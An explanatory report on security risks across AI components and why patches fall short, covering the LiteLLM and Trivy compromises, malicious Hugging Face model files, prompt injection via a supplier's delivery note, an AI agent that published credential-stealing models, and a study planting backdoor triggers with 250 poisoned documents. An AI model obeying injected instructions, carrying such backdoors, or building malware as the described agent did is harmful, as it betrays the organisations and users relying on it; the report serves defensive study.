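# Security risks spread across AI models, data and tools, and the limits of patching

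## What an AI system is built from and what a patch does

An AI system is a trained model together with the software, data and services that people need to use it. The model is a large file of learned numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The other parts include programming libraries, stores of documents, configuration files, prompts in plain English, and tools, which are programs or services that the model can call, for example to read mail or run code. Each separately made part is a component. An organisation that runs an AI system usually makes only a few of its components and downloads or rents the rest. An attacker can corrupt one of these outside components and use it to reach the organisation. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack.

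Ordinary software has the same exposure and a well-practised remedy. When someone finds a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can use to cause harm, the maker sends users a patch, a change that removes or blocks the weakness. Much of an AI system is ordinary software that patches can repair in the same way. The rest is harder to repair because developers don't write the weights line by line, so they can't open them and correct a line, and because some functions do damage while working as designed. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues at the research institute RAND (2026) sorted the weaknesses of generative AI into 31 classes and judged many of them only partly patchable.

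### One request through a company assistant

Suppose a manufacturer provides an assistant for its purchasing staff. An employee asks it what the firm agreed with its steel supplier about late deliveries, and tells it to email the answer to the warehouse manager. She sees a text box and, a few seconds later, a reply. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from an industry group, describes much of the system that typically lies between the text box and the reply.

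Her question first passes through a guardrail, a filter or rule that blocks unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. This one checks for personal data and known attack patterns. The filtering software probably comes from a vendor or an open-source project, and the firm chose the rules. Next, the application places her question inside a prompt template, a fixed text that specifies the model's job, the form of the answer and the tools the model may use. The firm's developers may have written the template, or it may have come with the application.

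The model was not trained on this firm's contracts, so the application looks them up. An embedding model, often another company's product, turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A database compares that list with the lists stored for passages from the firm's files and returns the closest-matching passages. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. The firm's lawyers drafted the contract, but the supplier wrote the delivery notes and half of the email thread, so people outside the firm supply some of the text the model reads.

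The application then combines the template, question and passages into one text and sends it to the model. A large AI developer trained the model, in large part on text from the public internet. A second company may have fine-tuned it (trained it further for a narrower purpose), and a cloud provider may run it.

To send the email, the model produces a structured request that names the mail tool and fills in a recipient and a message. An adapter translates the request into a call to the mail service and returns the result to the model. Many applications make such connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI applications to tools and data sources. A stranger may have written the adapter and published it online. A model that takes actions in this way, rather than only producing text, is an agent. A last guardrail checks the reply and may block or rewrite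 it before the employee sees it.

Even this small errand involves a model developer, a cloud provider, several open-source projects, a mail vendor and a steel company. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that having so many parties makes it difficult to settle who is responsible when something fails. It also limits what each party can repair. The firm can rewrite its own prompt template right away, but for most of the other parts it has to wait for someone else to fix them or stop using them.

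### How much software lies underneath

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, a 2026 paper by Cesarano and Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, divides this software into four layers. The data layer gathers, cleans and labels training material, and prepares the documents that a running system searches. The training layer turns data into model weights. The inference layer combines a model with prompts, retrieval, tools and guardrails and serves the result to users. Almost everything in the purchasing example happens in this layer. The infrastructure layer supports the other three and consists of build systems, monitoring software, and containers, which bundle a program with whatever it needs to run.

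To measure this, they assembled a reference stack. For each role in the four layers, such as a model registry or a database for retrieval, they had a language model propose open-source projects. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production, and they fixed one released version of each. That left 48 projects. They then used package managers, the tools programmers use to install software, to list each project's dependencies, their dependencies, and so on to the end of the chain.

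The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and the full dependency chain contains 11,508 packages. The projects have 82.6 million lines of their own code, and the packages add 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. For each line of code in the projects an operator selects, the dependencies add nearly four that the operator did not select. Shared infrastructure accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines, and a fault there can affect every layer without involving any AI-specific code.

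No company runs exactly this stack, and a firm that rents its model over the internet would install much less of it. In other respects the figures are too low. For C and C++ projects, the researchers counted only direct dependencies, and they left out graphics drivers that a program loads while running. The 392 million lines also cover only code, so they exclude models and datasets, which are components too.

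### Parts that people can read and parts that they cannot

Cesarano and Monperrus also distinguish symbolic artifacts from trained artifacts, and this distinction matters more for patching than the layers do. Symbolic artifacts include container images, training scripts, prompt templates and deployment settings. A person or a program wrote them as explicit logic, so an engineer can work out their behaviour by inspecting them. Trained artifacts are model weights and anything derived from them by fine-tuning, compressing or merging. Their behaviour comes from parameters that data and chance shaped during training, and inspection alone does not reveal it.

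An engineer comparing two versions of a training script can see which line changed and usually say what the change does. Two versions of a model, however, differ in an enormous number of values, and no single value means much on its own. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly notes that a conventional application keeps a sensitive item at a particular place in memory, whereas a neural network spreads what it has learned across countless weighted connections.

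Engineers can still check a weights file for tampering in transit. They compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the one the publisher posted. If the two match, the file is the one the publisher released. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), a government guide to supply-chain risks, cautions that this check cannot detect changes made before publication. With conventional software, an independent party can sometimes also rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the published version. Retraining a model does not provide the same check. Two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. This is one of four gaps that the KTH researchers identify, in verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability.

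Prompt templates don't fit neatly into this scheme. Anyone can read one, but its effect depends on the model that processes it, so the same template may produce different output after a provider updates the model. Reading a template is useful because it shows what the developers asked for, but a programmer learns more from reading code.

### From a reported flaw to an installed fix

Suppose a researcher finds that the purchasing assistant's PDF library will run code hidden in a malformed file. Under the usual practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, she tells the library's maintainers privately and gives them time to prepare a fix before anyone publishes the details. The flaw also receives a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability in a product, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

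Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations assign the identifiers, and the one with the closest connection to the product, often its supplier, gets the first opportunity. It must publish a record within 72 hours of making an identifier public. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected and, where known, the type or cause of the vulnerability. It should also list the repaired versions. A flaw can receive a CVE identifier before a fix exists and may then remain unfixed for years. When a flaw affects several AI systems, their suppliers also have to coordinate with one another, which *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, identifies as a particular difficulty.

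The users' part of the work then begins. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by NIST, starts with whether an organisation knows that it runs the faulty software, down to the level of individual packages. In a stack like the KTH one, this is hard to know without an automated inventory. If the organisation does run the software, staff obtain the patch, confirm that it is genuine, test it, distribute it and install it, often with a restart. They then check that it has taken effect, and keep checking, because a colleague may uninstall it or restore an old version from a backup.

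Any of these steps can stall. The vendor may not have released a patch yet or may have abandoned the product, or the firm may have to wait for a night when it can switch the system off. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that a patch can also alter security settings and create a new vulnerability while fixing the old one.

The process is under unusual strain in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching code with AI. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly release in July, and according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), a run of outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and US government agencies suggests that hurried patching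 is itself breaking things. *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article for the news site The Record, reports that Google's threat researchers found attackers are getting better at using AI to study published patches and exploit the flaws behind them. This makes it riskier to delay installing a patch.

Souppaya and Scarfone describe several ways an organisation can respond to a vulnerability besides patching it, such as accepting the risk, adding other protections, buying insurance or removing the product. In their view, only installing a patch or a newer version can eliminate the vulnerability completely "without removing functionality". This depends on the kind of fault that patches were made for. Such a fault is unwanted and sits in a specific part of the code, which the maker can change while leaving the rest alone.

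The CVE Program also counts vulnerabilities by what can be fixed separately. It tells its members to give separate identifiers to vulnerabilities that are "independently fixable", and to use one identifier when several products share the same faulty code. It is unclear what would count as a single vulnerability when a model has a bad tendency. Members may not refuse an identifier solely because of the type of technology, so AI products are not excluded. Under another rule, however, getting past an inherently imperfect detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability, and on a plain reading that covers many ways around a guardrail.

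Conventional software is not always patchable either. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper comparing security testing of AI with that of other systems, gives two examples. Spectre is a class of weaknesses in modern processors with no general fix, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another how to route internet traffic, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. The paper argues that AI differs in degree, since small code changes often fix ordinary vulnerabilities, while many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix.

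### Four ways for the same assistant to do harm

The purchasing assistant could contain a coding flaw, like the one in the PDF library. LeMay, Scarfone and Mell (2012) call such flaws "purely negative" in *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)*, another NIST publication. They are unintended errors that benefit no one, so a patch can remove them without users losing anything.

Attackers may also alter a component deliberately. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a version of the library that contains malicious code. Attackers can tamper with a model through data poisoning, which means placing material in its training data so that the trained model behaves as they want. The Australian Signals Directorate considers poisoning hard to detect because datasets are large and complex, especially if the data was corrupted at the source. Poisoning may create a backdoor, which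 is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. A backdoored model could summarise the firm's contracts correctly for months and then misstate the penalty clause whenever a certain phrase occurred. An attacker can also add a backdoor by changing a finished model's weights.

The usual response to an altered library is to replace it with a clean version, if one exists. The CVE system only partly covers such cases. Its rules generally do not count malicious code as a vulnerability, but a legitimate product that someone has made malicious may qualify.

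Prompt injection is text in content a model reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. It requires neither a coding flaw nor an altered component. Whoever controls the steel supplier's mailbox could add a sentence to a delivery note telling the assistant to forward the contract to an outside address. NIST calls this form indirect because the attacker never interacts with the model and only changes a document that the application will later retrieve. NIST attributes many such attacks to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. It compares them to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers normally prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately. The model in the purchasing example receives both as one long text, and nothing about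 the text's form guarantees that the model will treat the delivery note only as information.

That leaves misuse of intended functionality, which is harm done through a function that works as its makers designed it. Suppose the firm lets the assistant answer routine questions from suppliers by email. A competitor writes in under a plausible name, asks for the current prices and gets them, because the assistant was set up on the belief that only suppliers would ask. According to LeMay and colleagues, misuse occurs when a designer makes a trust assumption in order to offer a useful feature and an attacker violates it. Their example is an email program that displays formatted messages, which lets a fraudster hide a link's real destination behind harmless-looking text. Turning off all formatting would stop this but would also remove the feature. They distinguish misuse from insecure settings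 because correcting an insecure setting changes only a program's security.

The line between prompt injection and misuse is debatable. The Coalition for Secure AI describes hidden instructions in reference documents as attacks that exploit a system's intended functionality, and the assistant is meant to read documents. It still helps to distinguish the two. The sentence in the delivery note makes the assistant obey someone with no authority over it, which the firm never wanted any document to do. Misuse relies on something the firm did want, such as the assistant answering a supplier's question about prices. One incident can involve both, or start with a coding flaw and end in misuse.

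*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of vendors' disclosure policies, cites OpenAI's explanation that model security issues are poorly suited to a bug bounty programme because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google made a similar argument in its programme for abuse reports. The study also raises the question of what it would mean for a data scientist to "patch" a model, and whether retraining would count.

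### The repair test

This report uses five questions, called the repair test, to compare fixes as different as a corrected library, a retrained model and a tighter guardrail. The questions can be asked about any fix, but they were written for the cases that follow and are not an industry standard.

1. Can anyone locate the fault?
2. Can they remove it without losing wanted behaviour?
3. Can they show that the fix works?
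4. Can the fix reach every copy?
5. Does it undo harm already done?

Many answers will be "partly", and a fix that does badly on one question may still be well worth installing.

Locating the fault in the PDF library means finding the lines that mishandle the malformed file. With a model, the investigators may only be able to identify which model misbehaves. That can be enough if they have a clean replacement, but it helps little if they need to keep the model.

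A flaw differs from a misused feature in that it can be removed without losing anything useful. LeMay and colleagues consider instant-messaging software that lets friends send each other files, and an attacker who poses as a friend to send a malicious one. The only remedy they could name was to uninstall the software. Many fixes for AI systems will fall between removing a flaw cleanly and uninstalling the software, such as a guardrail that stops some attacks but also some legitimate requests.

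Confirming that a fix is installed does not show that it works. With code, a tester can repeat the attack and read the changed lines to see why it now fails. Fixes to code are still sometimes incomplete, and the CVE rules allow a new identifier for the weakness that remains. With a model, repeating the attack shows that the same input no longer succeeds, but it gives little evidence about rephrased versions. A tester also cannot try a backdoor's trigger without knowing what it is.

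Whether a fix reaches every copy of a model depends largely on who holds the copies. A company that runs a model as an online service can replace it for all its customers at once. Weights that thousands of people have downloaded are harder to replace, particularly because users compress, fine-tune and merge them. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that compressed and converted versions often circulate under the original's name. Many ordinary patches for AI software also go uninstalled. Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026) takes the figure in its title from a report by Orca Security, a vendor. The figure counts alerts for which a fix was available, and one neglected package can trigger many alerts, so it does not mean that 99.9% of companies never patch. It is consistent with Orca's finding that 81.2% of companies running AI packages have at least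 one known vulnerability.

Even a perfect patch usually fails the last question. Repairing the PDF library does not undo the leak of a contract. After a break-in, Souppaya and Scarfone note, an organisation will probably have to install the missing patch anyway, and also restore its systems to a known good state or rebuild them from scratch. In an AI system, damage can also persist in the retrieval database and the training data. A planted document stays in the database until someone deletes it. Operators also feed logs of past conversations back into training, so the output of a compromised assistant can end up in the data for the next model.

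## Malicious code in a shared library and in model files

Conventional fixes handle malicious code better than any other way of corrupting an AI system. Engineers can find the code and delete it without removing anything users want. It can arrive in a software library or in the files people download as a model, and attackers used both routes in 2026. The fixes mostly fell short where the code had already run.

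LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. It is available from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public service from which programmers install Python libraries. Developers and automated systems install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times in a typical week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions on PyPI that stole passwords and keys. LiteLLM was a valuable target because the computers that run it often hold keys for several AI providers and credentials for databases and cloud accounts.

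### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for security problems. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automated build system in late February and stole a privileged access token. Trivy's team disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some that still worked. On 19 March the attackers used that remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

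They also altered a companion component that runs Trivy inside other projects' automated builds. Those builds usually request a version by its label, and a project can move a label from one piece of code to another. The attackers moved 76 of the component's 77 labels to their own code, so a build that had used the same version for years now ran the attackers' code instead. Because the altered script ran the real scan after stealing credentials, users saw the output they expected.

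LiteLLM's developers ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check on their releases. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe three weaknesses in that arrangement. The build system didn't pin Trivy to an exact version, so it could pick up a malicious one. Every step of the build shared one environment. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the scanner could read. Dholakia and Jaff believe that a compromised copy of Trivy read them during a scan.

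With those credentials, the attackers did not need to change LiteLLM's source code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers' incident page, gives initial evidence that the attackers bypassed the official build process and uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. The public source code stayed clean, so even a careful review of it would not have revealed the attack.

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Accounts differ on how long they remained available. The maintainers say about 40 minutes, and *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, says 46. PyPI reports two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which would put the quarantine shortly after 13:00. PyPI's figure is probably the most reliable, since PyPI imposed the quarantine and published its timeline nine days later. The maintainers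 ask anyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 that day to check which version they received, and that window covers all three estimates.

### What the releases stole, and from how many systems

Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, the SSH keys people use to log in to other computers, and tokens that control clusters of servers. They sent what they found to web addresses that resembled those of LiteLLM and a security vendor.

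The two versions differed in when the theft began. FutureSearch found that the code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, so many developers who used the library in other ways were unaffected. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes every time it starts. Python's standard installer is a Python program, so with that installer the theft began during installation. A bug in the file made each copy of the malware start another copy, and the resulting flood of processes drew attention to the attack. Without the bug, the release might have stayed up longer.

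PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, while FutureSearch counted 46,996 over a shorter window. The rates are roughly 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute, so the different time windows explain most of the gap. Neither figure is the number of victims, because one company's build system may download the same package many times, and some of those who downloaded 1.82.7 never ran the harmful code.

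Who received a malicious version depended partly on luck and partly on how each project had specified its dependencies. FutureSearch identified 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted one of the malicious versions. Someone could install one of these packages without ever having heard of LiteLLM. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was latest. Customers who used the maintainers' official container image were safe because it pinned its dependencies.

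In August the security vendor CloudSEK published larger figures, with data on more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 automated build pipelines that the campaign may have exposed. The data covers the scanners Trivy and KICS as well as LiteLLM, and CloudSEK warns that exposure doesn't prove a compromise. SOCRadar, another security vendor, uses this data to describe the LiteLLM release as the last stage of five days of collection that began with Trivy.

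Mercor, which provides training data, confirmed a major breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The company described itself as one of thousands of affected firms (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*).

### Why a clean release does not recover stolen credentials

The library was easy to repair. PyPI removed the two versions, and on 30 March the maintainers released version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline. They also compared earlier packages with the source code and confirmed that the last 20 releases were clean. This is a very good result on the repair test, since they located the fault, removed it without losing any feature and could show that it was gone. Reaching every copy took more work, because installers cache their downloads locally and a container image built that morning could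 keep the bad version indefinitely.

None of this affected the stolen credentials. A cloud key works for anyone who has it, so the thief's copy still works after the program that copied it is deleted. The owner has to rotate the key by issuing a new one and cancelling the old one. Datadog Security Labs therefore advises assuming that every credential on a machine that installed either version was exposed. CloudSEK also includes credentials that the machine held only in memory or could request from its cloud provider, so a company that replaced only its AI keys would have left many exposed credentials working.

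Trivy's team missed some credentials when it rotated them on 1 March, which led to the malicious releases of 19 March. The team contained that attack within hours, but the attackers regained access on 22 March and published two more malicious versions. On 27 March, malicious versions of Telnyx, a library for telephone services, also appeared on PyPI. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal publishing keys from developers' machines, use them to alter more packages, and then steal more keys from whoever installs those packages.

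The FBI's July 2026 alert, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP*, attributes the campaign to a criminal group and calls the stolen credentials "a persistent risk" that the group's associates are likely to exploit long after the break-ins. Australian police arrested two alleged members on 26 August, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. The arrests did not cancel any of the stolen keys. The CVE system doesn't help much either. The campaign received an identifier, CVE-2026-33634, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA soon added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to SOCRadar. A company can use such a record to search for affected software, but not to check whether anyone has changed the passwords.

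LiteLLM's developers are also working on the weakness that let the attackers in. They are separating tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments, so that a scanner can no longer read the publishing credentials. They are also replacing long-lived credentials with PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a system that accepts uploads only from a designated build workflow and issues credentials that soon expire. Trusted Publishers would have made the attack harder, because the attackers would have had to take over the build workflow instead of stealing a token. But they had managed something similar at Trivy a month earlier, so FutureSearch's claim that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack seems too strong.

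PyPI recommends that users adopt lock files, which record the exact version and fingerprint of every package a project uses, and a cooldown, which stops an installer from accepting very new releases. PyPI gives three days as an example, and the FBI suggests seven. Either delay would have blocked both LiteLLM versions. Aqua's commercial products similarly escaped the Trivy attack because they take in changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a review.

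However, a cooldown also delays security patches. PyPI therefore suggests combining it with a tool that checks for known vulnerabilities, and two popular update tools already exempt security fixes from the wait. A cooldown also works only if someone discovers the malware before the wait is over. A bug made the LiteLLM malware conspicuous, and a less noticeable version might have gone undetected for more than three days.

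### How loading a model can run code

Model files have often been programs as well as data, though they seem safer to download than libraries because people think of them as data. Many developers share their models on Hugging Face, a public platform for models and datasets. For years, the usual way to save a model relied on pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, and pickle files can run code when they are loaded.

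Pickle stores an object as a sequence of instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can name functions for Python to call. This lets programmers save almost anything, including complicated objects they defined themselves, but it also lets an attacker create a pickle file that calls a function to run commands on the computer. When someone loads the file, Python follows the instructions in order. The attacker's command runs, the weights load as usual, and the user gets a working model.

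JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* brought this danger to wide attention in February 2024. JFrog, a software security company, had found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when a user loaded them. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024), most seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, and JFrog considered ten truly malicious. One opened a connection that gave a remote attacker control of the user's machine. Hugging Face's own checks had caught none of the 100.

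The developers of PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, have since fixed much of the problem. From version 2.6, PyTorch by default accepts only the instructions in a model file needed to rebuild arrays of numbers and a few other simple objects. This is an ordinary patch, but it protects only people who have upgraded, and users can still turn the restriction off to load an old file.

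Code can also come with a model openly. Researchers who invent a new model design often need code that the standard libraries don't contain, so Hugging Face lets them put Python files next to the weights. A configuration file tells the loading software which files to use, and the software runs them only if the user sets an option called "trust_remote_code". There is no bug to fix, since some models need their own code, and a user who wants one of them has to read the code or trust its author.

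Attackers exploit that trust by posing as someone else. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a real OpenAI release almost word for word and added a loading script that installed malware on Windows computers. The security firm HiddenLayer exposed it, according to CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026). HiddenLayer reports that the malware collected screenshots and files containing cryptocurrency wallet keys. The number of real victims is unclear. Claw Times reports that most of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository looked automatically generated, and that someone may also have inflated the download count.

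### An AI agent that published malware

In November 2026 JFrog found a malware campaign that an AI agent had carried out. The company described it in a post, "The Agent That Robbed Itself", and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) sets out the findings in detail. JFrog has high confidence that the agent was ARTEX, a system built for attacking computers, running on the model GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

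On 24 November a new Hugging Face account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", which looked like a small language model. Its files contained a program for stealing credentials, and the agent had given that program several ways to run:

- The configuration file pointed to Python scripts, which would run for anyone who had switched on "trust_remote_code".
- Two pickle files contained the same code.
- The chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the form a model expects, tried to break out of the restricted environment in which it normally runs.

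Up-to-date software would have blocked two of these routes. PyTorch blocks the pickle files by default, and Hugging Face's standard library runs chat templates in a sandbox that stops the attack, though some servers process templates without one. The Python scripts would still have worked against anyone who allowed them to run.

The program sent the stolen credentials to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so a company watching its network would have seen only traffic to a site its developers use every day. ThreatRoundup suggests letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which would block this route without affecting normal use.

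Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The test worked, so the agent published its own API key, database password and task list. JFrog learned a lot about the operation, which included a phishing server, from this leak. The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories to probe another loading component. Five hours after the first upload, the same account, now renamed, published "mistral-7b-utterance".

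This one contained no weights. A user who tried to load it would have run the attacker's Python scripts before the software looked for a model. Hugging Face displayed no warning. One likely reason is that without weights there were no pickle files, which model scanners are built to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. The locations set up to receive stolen data were empty, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

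The case is therefore better evidence of what an agent can attempt than of harm done. The agent used known techniques and made an elementary mistake, but it tried several approaches in one day and switched to one that produced no warning. Hugging Face faced a more serious attack in July. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent system uploaded a malicious dataset and exploited flaws in the company's data processing to reach internal databases.

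### What file scanners catch

Hugging Face scans the files that people upload, and it has brought in two security companies, JFrog and Wiz, to improve the results. The Next Web (2026) reports that JFrog's system eliminated 96% of false positives, which are harmless models that a scanner flags. This is useful because people ignore a scanner that constantly raises false alarms, but the figure doesn't measure how many malicious models get through. The scanners look for known patterns, and The Next Web mentions one technique, nullifAI, that attackers designed to evade them.

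A recent scan suggests that malicious models are rare among those still online. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, as part of a project called Malspark, and found five malicious ones. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times. The count of five describes a single day and depends on what the scan could recognise. It would not have included the 13 repositories from the JFrog case, because Hugging Face had disabled them two days earlier.

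All five models used GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) counts 226,310 GGUF repositories, about 7% of the total. In two of the models, the attacker had attached a Windows program after the weights, where the loading software never reads. The chat template made the model begin each reply with a command that would unpack and start the program. The other three models produced instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever a user's message contained the words "What is". GGUF doesn't use pickle, and loading the files did not cause the damage in this case.

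A command in a reply has no effect until someone runs it. A person might notice something odd about it first, but a coding agent with permission to run commands could run it immediately. Hugging Face has since disabled the five repositories. When Faisal wrote, a copy of one model was still available on Ollama, another service that distributes models. Removing a repository also doesn't affect files that people have already downloaded.

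### What safetensors removes

The most thorough fix for pickle is to stop using it. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, can hold little besides the weights. A file begins with a header that lists the name, size and position of each array of numbers, and the numbers follow. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to carry out, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command. The loading software could still have an ordinary bug, which its developers could patch.

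Most models work the same after a switch to safetensors, because the weights are the same numbers in either format. The switch blocks a whole class of attacks, including new ones that a scanner might not recognise, but it protects only the weights file. The weightless model in the JFrog case would still have worked against a company that accepted only safetensors, because its code was in separate Python scripts. To get the full benefit, a firm also has to refuse custom code or review it before use, and inspect the chat template.

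Converting a pickle file to safetensors discards any hidden commands but copies every weight unchanged, so any backdoor trained into the model remains. A file scanner would report nothing, because the converted file contains only numbers.

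## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

A backdoor can enter a model through its training text, before there is a weights file to scan or convert. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it copied from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker can put documents there and wait for a developer to collect them. Earlier research assumed that the attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, which made the attack look impractical against large models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size tested. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

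### The experiment and its result

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They gave each model about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. That came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text.

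Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred tokens chosen at random. A model that learns from such documents should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. Anthropic explains in its own account of the study that the team chose this low-stakes behaviour because they could measure it directly after pretraining. Many backdoors that are more dangerous, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can be measured only after further training.

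To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish has a high score. A rise of more than 50 meant the output had visibly deteriorated. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

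The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The threshold is between those numbers and may be lower for larger models. Anthropic's charts show the trigger starting to work in the 7-billion and 13-billion models after they had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250.

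Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other settings. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers then fine-tuned two finished chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor.

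### What share of the data 250 documents make up

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing that total by the size of each training set gives their share of the data. The last column below shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to supply 0.1% of the data, a level used in earlier experiments.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share held by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
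|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

In the largest model's data, about one token in 619,000 was poisoned. If the attack had depended on the poisoned share of the data, matching the 0.0035% that worked on the smallest model would have taken about 5,400 documents rather than 250. A developer who trains a larger model on more text therefore gets no protection from the extra text, and the attacker has more places to put the same number of documents.

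The result is less alarming given Anthropic's view that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting any particular document into a developer's dataset than by the number of documents they could write. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

### How poisoned text could reach a training set

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied this difficulty in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content separately. If a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and put new content at the old address. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, at about $60. The list's publisher can block this attack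 by including a hash of each item, but developers who check the hashes will also reject content that changed for innocent reasons.

Carlini and colleagues also considered Wikipedia. Volunteers may reverse a malicious edit, but it can still enter a dataset if someone copies the site first. Souly and colleagues cite the Carlini team's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

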